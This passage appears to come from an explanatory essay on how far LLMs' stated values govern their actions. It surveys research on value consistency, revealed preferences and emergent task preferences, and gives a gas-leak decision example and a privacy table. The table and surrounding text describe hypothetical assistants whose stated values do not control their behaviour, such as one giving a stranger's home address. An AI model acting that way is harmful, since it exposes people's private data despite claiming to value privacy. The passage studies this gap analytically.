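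The same researchers added a group of AI agents to audit the models' work. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue brought it closer to the stated values more reliably than correcting the reasoning beforehand. Another AI system could therefore often recognize and repair the models' lapses, which suggests that the knowledge was available but did not control what the models wrote. However, the actions were only text written for characters, so a rude reply in the dialogue was not rudeness toward a real person.

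*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Rozen and colleagues that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them. If a model states different values when asked different questions, some choice of question will show a gap between its stated values and its actions, whatever it does.

A bad decision can also come from a false belief. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of wrong beliefs from the effect of preferences that differ from the user's. Researchers ask a model how likely various facts are and estimate from its choices how much it values each outcome. They then work out how much of the loss comes from each source.

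Suppose a model monitors a house for gas leaks and has to decide whether to wake the family. Let f be the cost of a false alarm, m the cost of missing a leak, and p the probability of a leak. The model should wake them if

p × m > (1 − p) × f.

The family considers a missed leak 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the model should wake them whenever the chance of a leak is above about 0.1 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent but the model puts it at 0.01 per cent and lets them sleep, its belief is at fault. If it correctly puts the chance at 20 per cent and still lets them sleep, its preferences are at fault, because it is acting as if a missed leak were at most four times as bad as a false alarm.

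The method uses only a model's observable behaviour, which its developers acknowledge can't reveal the mechanism inside. This matters for reference. A model that avoids all "harm", but whose term covers only physical injury, will make the same choices as one that understands cruelty to be harm and doesn't mind it. Asking the model to classify cases can help to tell them apart. For example, an assistant that claims to value privacy may or may not give a stranger somebody's home address:

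| Does it call giving out the address a breach of privacy? | Does it give out the address? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It applies the value correctly in this case |
| Yes | Yes | Its stated value doesn't control what it does |
| No | Yes | Its term "privacy" leaves out this case |
| No | No | Something other than its concept of privacy prevents it |

Only the second row is a clear failure of motivation. The third is a failure of reference, like Delphi's use of "bad", and more examples or a better definition might correct it. In the last row, the assistant behaves well for the wrong reason and may behave badly next time. HAL would belong in the second row if somebody had given it Lenat's axiom and changed nothing else.

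In many of these experiments, the model only has to say what it would do, so its choices have no consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead gave twenty leading models from ten providers a choice of tasks and required them to perform the ones they chose. Some preferences were common across models. The paper suggests that many are "emergent", meaning that the training objectives don't easily explain them. If models acquire preferences that nobody trained them to have, reading a model's constitution won't reveal everything that guides its choices, though preferring one task over another is very different from being willing to harm people.
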